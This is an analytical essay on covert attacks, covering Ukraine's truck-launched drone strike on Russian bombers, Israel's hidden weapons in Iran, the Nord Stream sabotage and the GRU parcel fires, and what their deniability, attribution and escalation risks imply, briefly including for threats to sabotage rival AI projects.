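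The drones were also the cheap part of the operation. Ukraine has not published what it spent on agents, trucks, wages and smuggling. If those cost a hypothetical $10 million, the drones would be about 2% of the total, and the exchange would still be very good for Ukraine.

Each drone carried a little over 3 kg of explosive. That was enough because the drone only had to start a fire in an aircraft with a thin metal skin and tonnes of fuel on board, and the bombers at Olenya and Belaya were parked in the open. Some were ready for a mission. Ukrainian video shows several Tu-95s with cruise missiles already under their wings, and the size of the fires suggests that their tanks were full.

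Bombers were also valuable targets because, unlike modern fighters, they cannot be replaced with new ones of the same kind. Production of the Tu-95MS and the Tu-22M3 ended decades ago, and CSIS points out that their parts came from factories all over the Soviet Union, many of them now in other countries. Russia could repair some of its damaged bombers, perhaps with parts from stored ones.

Russia cannot replace the bombers themselves, but it can replace some of what they did, slowly and at much greater expense. OSW notes that Russia has resumed production of the Tu-160 in an updated version and is gradually replacing the Tu-95MS with it. Smaller aircraft have taken over part of the Tu-22M3's work.

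### Russia's missile attacks afterwards

The attack did not stop Russia's bombing of Ukraine and probably did not reduce it much. The Institute for the Study of War initially thought the attack might temporarily limit Russia's missile and drone launches. OSW disagreed within days because Russia had dozens of bombers ready to fly and usually sent up only a few to a dozen at a time, occasionally more than twenty. Russia could therefore lose four at Olenya and still launch the same attacks.

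Russia also relied much more on attack drones, which do not need bombers to launch them. By Ukraine's count, it launched 1,041 attack drones and decoys and 33 missiles between May 27 and June 3. A cruise missile does far more damage than a drone, so these counts understate the bombers' importance, but Russia could have continued most of its nightly attacks even if it had lost many more bombers.

Russia attacked again on the night of June 5, and the Ukrainian news site Militarnyi reported that Russia launched 36 cruise missiles from Tu-160s because it had lost Tu-95s. If this is correct, Russia had found a substitute in less than a week. But it has few Tu-160s, and every mission adds to their wear. The surviving Tu-95s must also fly more missions. Liang cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate that Russia had 52 Tu-95s before Operation Spiderweb, though the federation warned that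 this number was quite uncertain. After seven losses, Russia probably had about 45.

Russia also moved some of its bombers farther east. TWZ had predicted that Russia might have to spread them over more bases, and thought this would severely limit their usefulness against Ukraine. Longer flights use up fuel, crews' time and the remaining life of old airframes. However, the former intelligence analyst Frank Ledwidge cautioned that the move could have been a planned rotation or an ordinary security measure. It is also unclear how much safer the bombers are farther east, since the attack destroyed seven bombers in Siberia. Shelters, guards and searches of passing trucks would probably protect them better against another attack launched from inside Russia.

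The operation therefore made a permanent but modest reduction in Russia's old bomber fleet. That is a real achievement for a country with no bombers that could reach Siberia, though much less than the first reports implied. A campaign of long-range strikes every few weeks might have worn the fleet down further, but Ukraine did not have the weapons for one against Belaya.

### Why Ukraine took credit

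Ukraine could hardly have hidden its role, since it was at war with Russia, nobody else had a comparable motive, and the Russian authorities held the trucks and drivers within hours. But it also chose to publicize the attack. By the evening of June 1, the SBU had officially confirmed its responsibility, according to Kyiv Post. It gave the operation's name and its own estimate of the damage, quoted a Ukrainian poet and promised to strike again. Photographs of the drones in their cabins followed, and on June 4 the SBU released a long video of the attack.

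Ukraine benefited from releasing its figures first. News outlets reported 41 aircraft and $7 billion days before the lower estimates appeared, and some analysts kept using the higher ones. CSIS, for example, wrote that the attack had destroyed more than 40 aircraft. Ukraine also benefited from the timing, because Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the next day. The German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web* described the attack as an embarrassment for Russian military officials on the eve of the talks. A successful attack deep inside Russia also showed Ukrainians, and the governments arming them, that the war was not simply going Russia's way.

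Taking credit also let Ukraine deny outside involvement. Zelensky told ABC News that the SBU had used only Ukrainian weapons, and both American and Ukrainian sources said that Washington had no advance notice. This mattered because the aircraft could carry nuclear weapons, and if Ukraine had stayed silent, Russian officials could more easily have suggested that the United States was behind an attack on their nuclear forces. They could still have made the accusation, but Ukraine's detailed account made it less convincing.

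Ukraine lost little by openly claiming the attack. It was already at war with Russia, as Britain was with Germany at the time of the Vemork raid, and the method was already clear from the trucks.

### Putin's response and the nuclear question

Russia's defense ministry admitted the same day that several aircraft had caught fire in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions, DW reported. The ministry called the operation a terrorist attack, said it had repelled attempts in three other regions and reported no casualties among military personnel or civilian staff. In its first public comment, the Kremlin said that Putin had received information as events unfolded and that investigators were at work. On June 4, Putin chaired a long televised cabinet meeting without mentioning the air bases, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Putin stays silent on Ukraine’s drone attack that hit 41 Russian bombers*.

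Putin was less reticent in private. CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* (2025) reported that, after a 75-minute phone call that day, President Trump wrote that Putin had said "very strongly" that he would have to respond. One of the American officials who spoke to Reuters worried that Moscow would take a much harder line in negotiations. The heavy attack on the night of June 5 may have been the retaliation Putin had in mind, but it is hard to be sure because Russia had already been increasing its attacks. It had set a record of 472 drones in a day on June 1 itself, and most of those were presumably in flight or ready to launch before anyone in Moscow knew about the trucks.

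Some Russian commentators wanted a much stronger response. An article on the news site Pravda.ru argued that attacks on nuclear-capable aircraft could weaken Russia's nuclear forces and might therefore justify using nuclear weapons under Russia's published nuclear doctrine. The doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, does list as a condition for nuclear use an enemy's action against critical government or military sites if their loss would disrupt Russia's ability to respond with nuclear weapons.

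Spiderweb fits the first half of that condition much better than the second. The bases were plainly very important military sites, and the Tu-95MS counts as a strategic nuclear bomber under New START, the treaty that limited Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons. But the operation destroyed only about a tenth of the bomber force and didn't damage Russia's land-based missiles or missile submarines, which together carry most of its nuclear warheads. Russia could still respond to a nuclear attack almost exactly as it could before.

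Another condition in the doctrine covers a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border. Spiderweb's drones crossed the border as freight and took off a few kilometers from their targets, so on a literal reading that condition did not apply either. An attacker would be rash to rely on that reading, because the wording is loose enough for Russia's leaders to decide for themselves whether an attack qualified, and one purpose of the doctrine is to keep enemies unsure how Russia would respond.

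Ukraine had a straightforward military reason to destroy bombers that were loaded with conventional missiles and about to attack its cities, but Russia could see the same aircraft as part of its nuclear deterrent. The danger of escalation would have been greater if the attack had destroyed 34% of the force, as Ukraine claimed, or if Russian commanders had believed for a few hours that it was the start of something larger. An attack on several bases at once, with no warning and no obvious place of origin, is easy to misread. Putin had faced Ukrainian attacks for more than three years, which probably made a misreading less likely. Ukraine's quick announcement that the operation was its own and was over may also have helped.

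It is reassuring that Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but this is only one case, between countries already at war, and the damage was limited. According to Liang, General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, wondered aloud the day after the attack what the United States would do if it were attacked the same way. American bombers also carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, and the United States is far less used to being attacked at home.

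### The drivers

The FSB arrested all four surviving drivers. Although Zelensky said publicly that they had known nothing and were just doing their jobs, investigators charged them with terrorism as part of a group and with illegally acquiring and transporting explosives. The Insider's *Russian truck drivers who unknowingly transported Ukrainian drones during Operation Spiderweb* reported that the men could face life in prison. The drivers denied the charges and said they had called the authorities and tried to knock the drones down.

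By May 2026 the investigators had finished a case file of about 90 volumes. They named the Timofeevs and another man as the suspected organizers, but had none of them in custody. The prosecutor general's office then refused to approve the indictment. *Суд освободил из СИЗО дальнобойщиков по делу об атаке дронов* (Fedoskov, 2026), a report from a Murmansk news agency, explains that the investigators had found no direct evidence against the drivers and too little circumstantial evidence to take them to court. Prosecutors sent the case back, and the investigators appealed.

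The Moscow City Court released the drivers on September 16, 2026, after more than fifteen months in jail, when it refused to extend their detention. They still face charges, according to Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026), although some reports make it sound as if they had won their case. They have to stay in Moscow instead of going home to Chelyabinsk, and investigators can summon them at any time. They may not use the internet or talk to each other. Investigators had closed the case against Pytikov in February, eight months after his death.

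A Russian prosecutor's admission that the evidence was too weak supports Ukraine's account better than any Ukrainian statement could, because the Russian state had every reason to want a conviction. It also means that after more than a year of investigation, with the trucks, the phones and four witnesses available, Russia had nobody in custody who had knowingly taken part. Ukraine protected its own agents well, but it left the drivers, whose job paid about $600 a month, to face the FSB, and one of them to die beside a highway.

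## Israel's hidden drones in Iran, June 2025

Twelve days after Spiderweb, Israel also attacked with weapons it had hidden inside the target country, but it sent about 200 fighter aircraft as well. At about 3 a.m. Israel time on June 13, 2025, it began Operation Rising Lion, a twelve-day campaign against Iran's nuclear program, its ballistic missiles and the commanders in charge of them. The hidden weapons were meant to help the aircraft enter Iranian airspace and to weaken Iran's retaliation.

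### What Israel had placed in Iran

Most of the story comes from unnamed Israeli officials. An Israeli security source described the operation in Ynetnews' *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals*. The source said Mossad teams had left guided weapons in open country near Iran's surface-to-air missile batteries, and operators fired them by remote control when the air campaign began. Weapons carried on vehicles then disabled more air-defense sites, according to the source, and explosive drones from a secret base near Tehran attacked ballistic missile launchers that Iran could have used to retaliate against Israel.

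The investigative newsroom ProPublica interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, who said that about 70 commandos opened fire at 3 a.m. and that a second group attacked the next day. Each group had 14 teams of four to six people. None of the commandos were Israeli. Mossad had recruited them in Iran and neighboring countries and trained them for about five months. The Jerusalem Post's *David Barnea shares Mossad role in Nasrallah assassination, Iran war details* refers to "hundreds of agents", which presumably includes people who stored equipment or watched targets.

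It is unclear whether the hidden weapons struck before the aircraft or alongside them. *Israeli Commandos Attacked Iranian Air Defenses With Drones From Inside The Country* (Newdick, 2025) cites an Israeli report that drones hit missile launchers at an air-defense site near Tehran shortly before the main attack. But the commandos started at 3 a.m., which is also when the first airstrikes began, according to *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive*, a chronology from FPRI, an American research institute. Any gap was probably minutes at most. Tehran is about 1,500 km from Israel, so the first jets must have taken off well before anyone knew whether the hidden weapons would work.

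| Hidden weapons | Target, according to Israeli officials | When | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided weapons near air-defense sites | Surface-to-air missile batteries | As the air attack began | Mossad video, and launcher remains shown by Iran |
| Weapons on vehicles | Air-defense sites | Later the same night | Very little |
| Explosive drones near Tehran | Ballistic missile launchers | The same night | Mossad video, and a drone and workshop shown by Iran, perhaps from another site |

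### What others could confirm

Mossad released videos of the operation the same day. To Newdick, they appeared to show operators in Iran using the Spike, a small Israeli guided missile designed to destroy armored vehicles. Al Jazeera's *How Israel launched attacks from inside Iran to sow chaos during war* reported that Iranian state media showed the remains of customized Spike launchers and that the authorities blamed "terrorist Mossad agents". This is better evidence than the videos because Iran had little reason to invent such an embarrassing discovery.

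Iranian state media also showed a one-way attack drone that Israeli forces had supposedly built in Iran. An analyst for the Open Source Munitions Portal noted manufacturing equipment and spare parts beside it, which strongly suggested that it had been made or assembled there. France 24's journalists also described covert drone production in Iran, according to EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, a roundup from Europe's public broadcasters.

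It is well established that Israel had missiles and drones inside Iran and used some of them, but there is much less evidence about what they hit. A senior Israeli official told ProPublica that the teams destroyed "one hundred percent" of the batteries the air force had assigned to them. Iranian media said the attackers missed and fled without their equipment. Israel has not published a list of those batteries, so outsiders cannot check either claim. Destroying every target would be remarkable for so many small teams using small weapons, especially as Ukraine's drones had confirmed successes at only two of the five bases they targeted. But Iran's air defenses did little that night, which is hard to reconcile with the Iranian account.

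The Israeli accounts also contradict each other. Israeli officials told ProPublica that the agents had orders to leave little or nothing behind, and compared what Iran had found to gum wrappers. In *Operation Rising Lion*, a report by Wald, Fox and colleagues (2025) for JINSA, a pro-Israel institute in Washington, other Israeli officials said the operatives had left advanced weapons behind on purpose, to show what Israel could do. Both versions suit Mossad, because each presents Iran's discovery as an Israeli success.

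Israel released videos of the operation to show Tehran how vulnerable it was and discourage a harsh response, according to Ynetnews' *Rare footage shows Mossad deploying precision strike systems inside Iran*. David Barnea, who led Mossad at the time, told a closed audience in October 2026 that the agency also wanted to provoke so many arrests that Iran could not pick out the real agents, The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-Mossad chief* reports. Exaggeration would have helped with both aims, so the videos are weak evidence of the operation's results, though still useful evidence of the weapons.

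Satellite images cannot settle whether a weapon came from Israel or from a nearby field, because a burned radar may look much the same either way. On the day of the attack, Parry, Carl and Ganzeveld (2025), in *Iran Update Special Edition*, listed 11 places where imagery confirmed strikes and 15 where it did not. The confirmed sites included an air-defense radar in Hamedan province and an air-defense base in Tehran province. The list calls all of them airstrikes and does not separate out the hidden weapons. Although the analysis was independent, many of its facts came from Israel, and its account of the secret drone base relied on Israeli military posts and press reports.

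### What only the aircraft could do

By 6:25 that morning, Israel's air force had carried out five waves of attacks. FPRI counts about 200 fighters, more than 330 weapons and more than 100 targets. Wald and colleagues report that over the whole war, crewed aircraft flew 1,495 strike sorties and dropped 3,709 bombs on 2,879 targets.

Nobody has published a comparable count of the hidden weapons. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarized in JNS's *How the Mossad contrived to attack Iran from within*, described hundreds of smuggled drones. Even if Israel used them all, they would have carried only a small fraction of the explosive the aircraft dropped.

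The aircraft also attacked the nuclear sites, where small weapons would have been little use. On the first day they destroyed the above-ground part of a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, according to RUSI's *Operation Rising Lion*, which covers the first 72 hours. They also damaged the nuclear complex at Isfahan. At that stage nobody had confirmed damage to the much larger underground plant at Natanz, and international inspectors had seen none at Fordow, which is roughly 80 to 90 meters underground.

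Israel had no bomb that could penetrate deep enough to reach the Fordow enrichment site. ProPublica revealed that Israel had drawn up a plan to smuggle elite commandos to the site, storm it, blow up the centrifuges and take the enriched uranium. The plan resembled the raid near Masyaf, but Fordow was much farther from Israel. Barnea thought it far too risky, because Iran might kill or capture some of Israel's best soldiers and spies. Israel hoped instead that the United States would join the war, and on June 22 American bombers dropped 12 of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz. Layton (2026), in *Middle power offensive air operations*, criticizes Israel for starting the war without its own means of damaging such important targets.

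Mossad could bring tons of weapon parts into Iran and arm dozens of people there, but its chief did not think a covert attack could deal with Fordow. He thought the site would require heavy bombers, even if another country had to supply them.

### Whose weapons silenced the air defenses

Israel destroyed about 80 of the 100 surface-to-air missile systems in the areas it attacked, along with 70 radars, according to Layton. He lists the covert teams as one of several means Israel used, along with missiles fired from beyond the defenses' range, surveillance drones that patrolled for 15 hours a day, and F-35 stealth fighters that found the defenses.

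It is difficult to tell from the Israeli military's statements how many air defense systems its jets destroyed and how many the hidden weapons did. The IDF's *Over 70 Iranian Aerial Defense Missile Batteries Have Been Struck* (2025), released on June 17, reports that fighter jets carried out about five waves of strikes on the air defenses. The hidden weapons destroyed at most ten of the 80 systems if jets destroyed the other 70, but some batteries may have survived the strikes, and jets may have bombed some that the commandos had already hit.

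If each of the 28 teams had destroyed one system, together they would account for about a third of the 80. But some teams attacked missile launchers instead, and others may have destroyed more than one system. It seems plausible that the teams destroyed between a tenth and a third of the systems, but this is little better than a guess.

These early strikes were probably important despite their small number. Most of the batteries assigned to Mossad were near Tehran, in areas where the air force had not operated before, according to officials cited by ProPublica. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* says that a long-range battery can shoot at an approaching aircraft but cannot defend against a swarm of drones launched close by. Israel could therefore attack these batteries from a direction they were not designed to defend.

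Analysts disagree about how much the covert operation contributed to Israel's control of the air. CSIS calls Israel's special operations "central" to it, but counts the killing of Iranian commanders among those operations. RUSI describes the covert operation as "complementary" and presumes that F-35s were also hitting air defenses in the first wave. Israel's chief of staff said that commando forces and deception, "among other things", had made control of the air possible. RUSI's more modest description fits the evidence better, because the public record does not show that any one method was indispensable.

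### Why Iran's missiles came late

Israeli officials said Iran had planned to answer an attack with 700 to 1,000 ballistic missiles. Instead, Iran first responded with about 100 drones, and its first large wave of missiles did not come until 18 hours after the war began, according to Wald and colleagues. There are several competing explanations for this difference.

On the first day, Parry and colleagues thought the hidden drones had disabled a significant number of launchers. The *Wall Street Journal* account in JNS says Mossad's teams neutralized dozens of missiles. But the officials cited by ProPublica mentioned only one launcher. They thought its loss had an outsized effect because Iran became afraid to expose the others. Israel put Iran's total at 480 launchers, so one was about 0.2% of them. Fear could still have caused some delay, but this explanation depends on Israeli analysts' beliefs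 about what the Iranians were thinking.

Wald and colleagues give most of the credit to air force attacks on missile bases. The Iranian analyst Saeed Leilaz gave a different explanation, reported in Iran International's *Israel sabotaged missiles and hacked air defenses, Iranian analyst says* (2025). He alleged that 120 to 150 launchers exploded when their crews activated them and that Israel had hacked the whole air-defense system. If he was right, sabotage did far more than the drones near Tehran, but he was one commentator speaking to a newspaper.

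The deaths of Iran's commanders may explain more of the delay than any of these. Israel's opening strikes killed the head of the force that controlled the ballistic missiles and the commander of its missile units. Someone has to order and coordinate a salvo of hundreds of missiles, and Iran had to replace these commanders while under attack. The hidden weapons probably added to the delay, but nobody can say by how many hours.

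### Would the air attack have cost far more without them?

Israel lost no crewed aircraft in twelve days. The officials who spoke to ProPublica called the commando attacks pivotal to this result. If they were right, the hidden weapons did much more for Israel than destroy equipment, because without them Iran might have shot down many aircraft or forced Israel to stop.

Israel has good reason to fear air defenses. It lost 109 aircraft to missiles and guns in the 1973 war, as Layton notes, and in 2025 it had only about 240 combat aircraft, by CSIS's count. Rescuing a crew shot down near Tehran would have been very difficult. Israel also wanted to kill senior commanders in the first few minutes, and a slower campaign that began with the outer air defenses and worked inward would have given them time to escape.

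Iran's defenses were already in poor condition. Israeli airstrikes in 2024 had destroyed many of them, and Euronews (2025), in an account based on interviews with ten Israeli officials, noted that those strikes had also weakened Iran's ability to retaliate. According to Layton, many of the remaining systems could not easily move or work together. Israel also used F-35s to protect its aircraft, and Wald and colleagues report that none entered Iranian airspace unless F-35s led the way.

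Before the war, Israeli planners expected to lose only a small number of aircraft. They presumably took the hidden weapons into account, so their forecast is not good evidence that the weapons were inessential. A forecast without the weapons would be far more useful, but Israel has not published one.

If "far more" meant ten fighters saved by the hidden weapons, Iran would otherwise have had to shoot down one in twenty of the roughly 200 that took part in the opening attacks. According to Wald and colleagues, Iran fired surface-to-air missiles at crewed aircraft only twice during the war, and neither attempt came close. That record partly reflects the damage Israel had already done, so it does not show how well intact defenses would have performed. But Iran did shoot down eight Israeli drones, so some of its batteries were still working, and they hit no crewed aircraft.

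Without the hidden weapons, Israel would therefore most likely have lost a few aircraft, started more slowly and left more Iranian commanders alive. Those are serious setbacks for a small country, and avoiding them justified Mossad's effort. But the air campaign probably would not have failed, since F-35s and long-range missiles could have attacked the same batteries, though with less surprise.

### Opening the way for bombers

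Ukraine had no bombers to send to Siberia, so its drones had to do all the damage. Israel's hidden weapons had a much easier job because they only had to disable an air-defense battery until aircraft arrived, and the next wave could attack whatever they missed. CEPA drew the same distinction, noting that Israel relied mainly on conventional air power rather than small drones.

Newdick doubted that Mossad could repeat the attack soon, since Iran would now be looking for other hidden bases. But Israel had less need to repeat it, because the attack had opened the way for air strikes that Israel could carry out every day. On the second night, more than 70 fighters attacked Tehran, and FPRI quotes an Israeli spokesman as saying that they stayed over the city for about two and a half hours.

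An attacker without an air force would have gained little from the same operation. It could have destroyed some air-defense batteries and a few missile launchers, but not Iran's nuclear plants or missile factories. The bombing damaged the missile factories, but Layton reports that Iran quickly repaired them and six months later was producing 300 ballistic missiles a month.

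## Sabotage that no state claimed

Ukraine claimed Operation Spiderweb within hours, but no state has claimed the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022 or the parcels that caught fire at freight sites in Germany, Poland and Britain in July 2024. German prosecutors blame Ukraine for the explosions, and several European governments blame Russia for the fires. Both countries deny responsibility. Neither was at war with Germany, which was harmed in both cases, so these attacks are a better guide than Spiderweb to what a state might get away with in peacetime.

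### The yacht and the pipelines

On September 26, 2022, explosions in international waters near the Danish island of Bornholm ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipes, which run along the Baltic seabed from Russia to Germany. Many Western politicians and commentators suspected Russia. Russia accused Britain, and in February 2023 the American journalist Seymour Hersh blamed US Navy divers. A month later, the *New York Times* and several German news organizations reported evidence pointing to a pro-Ukrainian group. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without naming anyone, but Germany continued its own.

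By August 2024, Germany had issued a warrant for a Ukrainian diving instructor, Volodymyr Z., over the Nord Stream attacks, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Warrant issued for Ukrainian diving instructor over Nord Stream pipeline attacks* (2024). A year later, Italian police arrested Serhii Kuznietsov during a family holiday on the Adriatic coast. Prosecutors consider Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, the ringleader, according to Knauth's *Sabotage an Nord Stream* (2026).

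The fullest public account of the evidence is *StB 60/25* (2025), a ruling in which Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH, refused to release Kuznietsov. Investigators think seven people sailed from the German island of Rügen on a chartered yacht, the *Andromeda*. They found traces of military explosives on its cabin table, of the same types as those on metal from the blast sites. Nobody had rented the yacht after that trip. The owner of a transport business testified that one of his drivers had picked up several people and their diving gear from the yacht and taken them to Ukraine. At the Polish border, one passenger showed a Ukrainian passport whose number belonged to a woman. An expert was almost certain that the man in its photograph was Kuznietsov.

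The group also came close to discovery when Polish border guards checked the crew in port, saw forged Bulgarian identity cards and evidently let them go.

All this makes a strong circumstantial case that the yacht was involved and that Kuznietsov was aboard, although he denies taking part and no court has reached a verdict. The case against a state is weaker. The judges called it highly likely that a foreign state had directed the attack, citing the explosives, the false papers, the crew's professionalism and the political motive. But a magazine investigation published by the Reporterpreis, a German journalism prize, describes a thrown-together team with less than $300,000 that needed enormous luck. If that is right, professionalism is poor evidence of a state's involvement. The false papers and military explosives still suggest that a state was involved, and Kuznietsov's service in a Ukrainian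 special unit suggests it was Ukraine. The Insider's *German court says Ukraine was responsible for sabotage of Nord Stream pipelines* reported that the ruling mostly refers to "a foreign state" but later makes clear that this means Ukraine.

Kuznietsov's lawyers had argued that the attack was obviously the work of a state, and that international law therefore gave him immunity as someone acting on a government's behalf. The judges agreed that a state was probably responsible, but they held that this immunity does not cover covert violence that infringes another country's sovereignty. They cited, among other precedents, the case of the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents sank in New Zealand in 1985. A government that sends agents on a deniable mission should expect that any who are caught may have good legal reasons to say it was responsible.

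### Extradition and trial

Germany's neighbors disagreed about whether to extradite suspects. *Extradition for Nord Stream Pipeline Blast* (Wahl, 2026) traces the two extradition cases. Polish police had detained Volodymyr Z., but on October 17, 2025, a Warsaw court refused to extradite him and released him. The court reasoned that any such attack would have been part of Ukraine's just defensive war and that Germany had no jurisdiction. Prime Minister Donald Tusk declared the case closed. According to a Bundestag (2026) document, he thought the real problem was that Nord Stream had been built at all.

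Italy's supreme court cited procedural grounds when it overturned a first decision to extradite Kuznietsov. A Bologna court ordered his extradition again on October 23, the supreme court upheld the order in November, and he arrived in Germany on November 27.

The Polish court was willing to treat the attack as legitimate if Ukraine had carried it out, so its ruling did not depend on Ukraine being innocent. Sympathy for Ukraine therefore protected the suspect as much as any doubt about who was responsible.

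Volodymyr Z., who was wanted on a German warrant, lost that protection when he traveled. In August 2026, Croatian police arrested him on the set of a Hollywood film inspired by the explosions, where he was advising the crew, according to ntv's *Nord Stream* (2026).

Kuznietsov's trial opened in Hamburg on October 14, 2026. He is charged with causing an explosion, damaging property, disrupting a public service and being an accomplice to war crimes by attacking civilian infrastructure. ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026) reported that his lawyers tried to stop the trial because Ukrainian secrecy law prevented him from speaking in his own defense. The judges rejected the request on October 27. In November they heard witnesses on the yacht's route. The Russian newspaper *Izvestia* reported in early December that the court had held nearly a third of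 its planned hearings, which would run until June 2027, and had no date for a verdict.

### What 45 months of deniability were worth

German prosecutors first publicly blamed the Ukrainian state on July 2, 2026, three years and nine months after the explosions. Ford (2026), in *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*, quotes their statement that the group acted "on the orders of state authorities in Ukraine". They did not specify which authorities. Taha (2026), in *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*, reported that a week later Ukraine's prosecutor general said his office had so far found no evidence of official involvement and offered Germany a joint investigation. Zelensky also denied that the state was involved.

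Some governments had reason to suspect Ukraine much earlier. The *Washington Post* reported in June 2023 that, three months before the explosions, a European intelligence service had told the CIA about a Ukrainian plan to attack the pipelines, and that the CIA had passed the warning to Germany. German authorities may therefore have suspected Ukraine almost from the start, even though they took 45 months to accuse it publicly.

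Ukraine has faced few consequences. Two of its citizens are in jail and it has suffered some embarrassment, but Germany did not impose sanctions or cut off its support. In April 2026, four months after the BGH ruling, Berlin assured Kyiv that military and civilian aid would continue, according to DW (2026). After the arrest in Croatia, Germany's foreign minister said he expected no strain on relations, Knauth (2026) reported in *Wadephul zu Nord Stream*. He also said the courts had an "absolutely free hand" to pursue the case. However, Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia's invasion* (2026) suggested that the trial could test Berlin's support.

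Deniability probably explains only part of this leniency. The explosions killed nobody. Nord Stream 1 had once carried about half the gas Germany used in a year, but Russia had shut it down about three weeks before the attack, and Nord Stream 2 had never opened. Germans lost a possible future supply rather than gas they were using. By the time prosecutors accused Ukraine, Germany was managing without the pipelines and was one of Ukraine's main military backers. Punishing Ukraine would have helped Russia. An attacker that Germany considered an enemy could not have relied on the same leniency.

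### Parcels from Vilnius

On July 20, 2024, a parcel caught fire at a DHL freight center at Leipzig/Halle Airport. Another burned near Warsaw the next day and a third in Birmingham, England, the day after that. A fourth failed to ignite. The fires injured nobody, but the head of Germany's domestic intelligence agency told parliament that October that only luck had kept the Leipzig parcel from burning in flight, which he thought would have brought down the plane.

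Investigators traced all four parcels to Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, where someone had posted them on July 19. One parcel had not burned, so they had an intact device to study. In October 2024, Polish prosecutors announced four arrests and said the group had been testing a route for sending similar parcels to the United States and Canada. On November 5, three and a half months after the first fire, the Lithuanian president's national security adviser publicly blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Lithuanian prosecutors announced in September 2025, almost fourteen months after the fires, that they had identified 15 suspects and that Russians linked to the GRU had organized the attacks. The Kremlin dismissed the accusations as unsubstantiated.

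The evidence is stronger against the recruits than against the officers who allegedly directed them, as one would expect when the recruits live in the European Union and the officers in Russia. The most direct evidence against the GRU may come from US intelligence. The *New York Times* reported in January 2025 that US agencies had intercepted GRU officers discussing the parcels. That would be close to proof, but the United States has not published the conversations, so outsiders cannot verify them. Still, separate investigations in several countries also concluded that the GRU was responsible, and nobody has offered a convincing alternative explanation.

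Governments responded by tightening the screening of air freight. The White House also privately warned President Putin's aides that the United States would hold Russia responsible if the parcels caused mass casualties, according to the same *New York Times* report. European governments imposed modest penalties. Poland closed the Russian consulate in Poznań in October 2024, citing sabotage in Poland and allied countries, and in December the European Union used a new program to sanction people and organizations, including a GRU unit, that it accused of Russian sabotage and disinformation. Neither measure was a response to the parcels alone.

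| | Nord Stream, 2022 | Parcel fires, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected sponsor | Ukraine | Russia |
| Time until officials publicly blamed it | 45 months | 3.5 months |
| Evidence against the people accused | Strong but circumstantial, no verdict yet | Parcels traced to their senders, one device intact |
| Evidence against the sponsor | Mostly inference from motive, methods and one suspect's military rank | Findings by several countries, reported intercepts |
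| Penalty for the sponsor | No sanctions, aid continued | A closed consulate and limited sanctions, partly for other attacks |

These penalties did not stop Russian sabotage. In May 2025, German police arrested two Ukrainians in Cologne and Konstanz over another suspected parcel plot. The charges were intelligence activities for sabotage (Generalbundesanwalt, *Arrest on Suspicion of, Inter Alia, Intelligence Activities for Sabotage Purposes*, 2025). OSW's *A new Ostpolitik?* (2026) counts more than 300 attempted acts of sabotage in Germany in 2025, many of which the security services attributed to Russia.

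Russia's deniability became shorter-lived over time. Germany took only four weeks to blame Russia for the Leipzig/Halle drone of August 2026. Each attack gives the victim evidence to compare with the next, and after enough attacks few people believe the denials.

### Why a victim might stay silent

Cormac and Aldrich's idea of implausible deniability fits the parcel fires well. By late 2024 few European governments believed the Kremlin's denial, but it was still useful. Because Russia never admitted to an act of war against NATO members, no NATO government had to decide how to respond to such an admission. Russia also already had a reputation for sabotage and faced heavy sanctions over Ukraine, so a little more blame did it almost no further harm.

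Austin Carson, a political scientist, looked at the victim's side in *Secret Wars* (2018). In his best-known case, the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over North Korea from late 1950. Washington knew, partly from intercepted radio traffic, but said nothing in public. If Americans had learned that Soviet airmen were killing American pilots, they might have demanded a much wider war. Moscow kept its pilots away from enemy territory, where they might be captured. Carson argues that each government could see the other's restraint and took it as a sign that the other side also wanted to keep the war limited.

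The American response to the parcels followed this pattern at first. The White House believed it knew who was responsible and made its threat in private, where Putin could back down unnoticed. But the secret lasted only months, whereas the Soviet pilots' role stayed officially hidden for decades. Governments today have less control over when their public finds out. In this case, several countries were investigating the parcels, their prosecutors had suspects to charge, and journalists were following the case.

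Nord Stream fits Carson's theory less well, since Germany and Ukraine are partners rather than rivals. Germany's silence also had a more ordinary explanation, since prosecutors needed years to build a case. They would also have made it difficult for the government to cover up the affair if it had wanted to.

### Three ways deniability can fail

An attacker that hides its role cannot control whom the victim blames. After the Nord Stream explosions, many people in NATO countries suspected Russia, and NATO promised a "united and determined response" to any deliberate attack on its members' infrastructure. If NATO had acted on those suspicions, it would have retaliated against Russia, the main owner of the pipelines. Misplaced blame might suit an attacker that wants two rivals to fight, but it would be a disaster for one that would be dragged into the war.

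Public anger may also leave a government little time to find out what happened. In February 1898, the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbor, killing about 260 men. Much of the American press blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war within ten weeks. In 1976 a study led by the American admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the cause was probably a fire in the ship's coal bunker. The explosion was not the only reason for the war, but Spain's denials, though probably true, did not prevent it. Carson's argument assumes that governments can keep an attack quiet, which they can't do when a ship sinks in a harbor or a building burns on live television.

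The third problem is that an unclaimed attack is a poor way to send a message. If Russia burned parcels to discourage support for Ukraine, it never said what European governments should do to make the fires stop, and those governments kept sending weapons. Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in a 2017 article that governments can nonetheless understand each other's covert actions quite well because their intelligence services see what the public does not. This is plausible for a long campaign, such as arming rebels, where the rival can watch the effort grow. A single fire is much harder to interpret because it could be a threat, a rehearsal or the work of an overeager local officer.

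Deniability did little to hinder whoever attacked Nord Stream, because they wanted to destroy the pipelines and didn't need anyone to change their behavior. But it is a serious handicap when the purpose is coercion, and this handicap also affects proposals to deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

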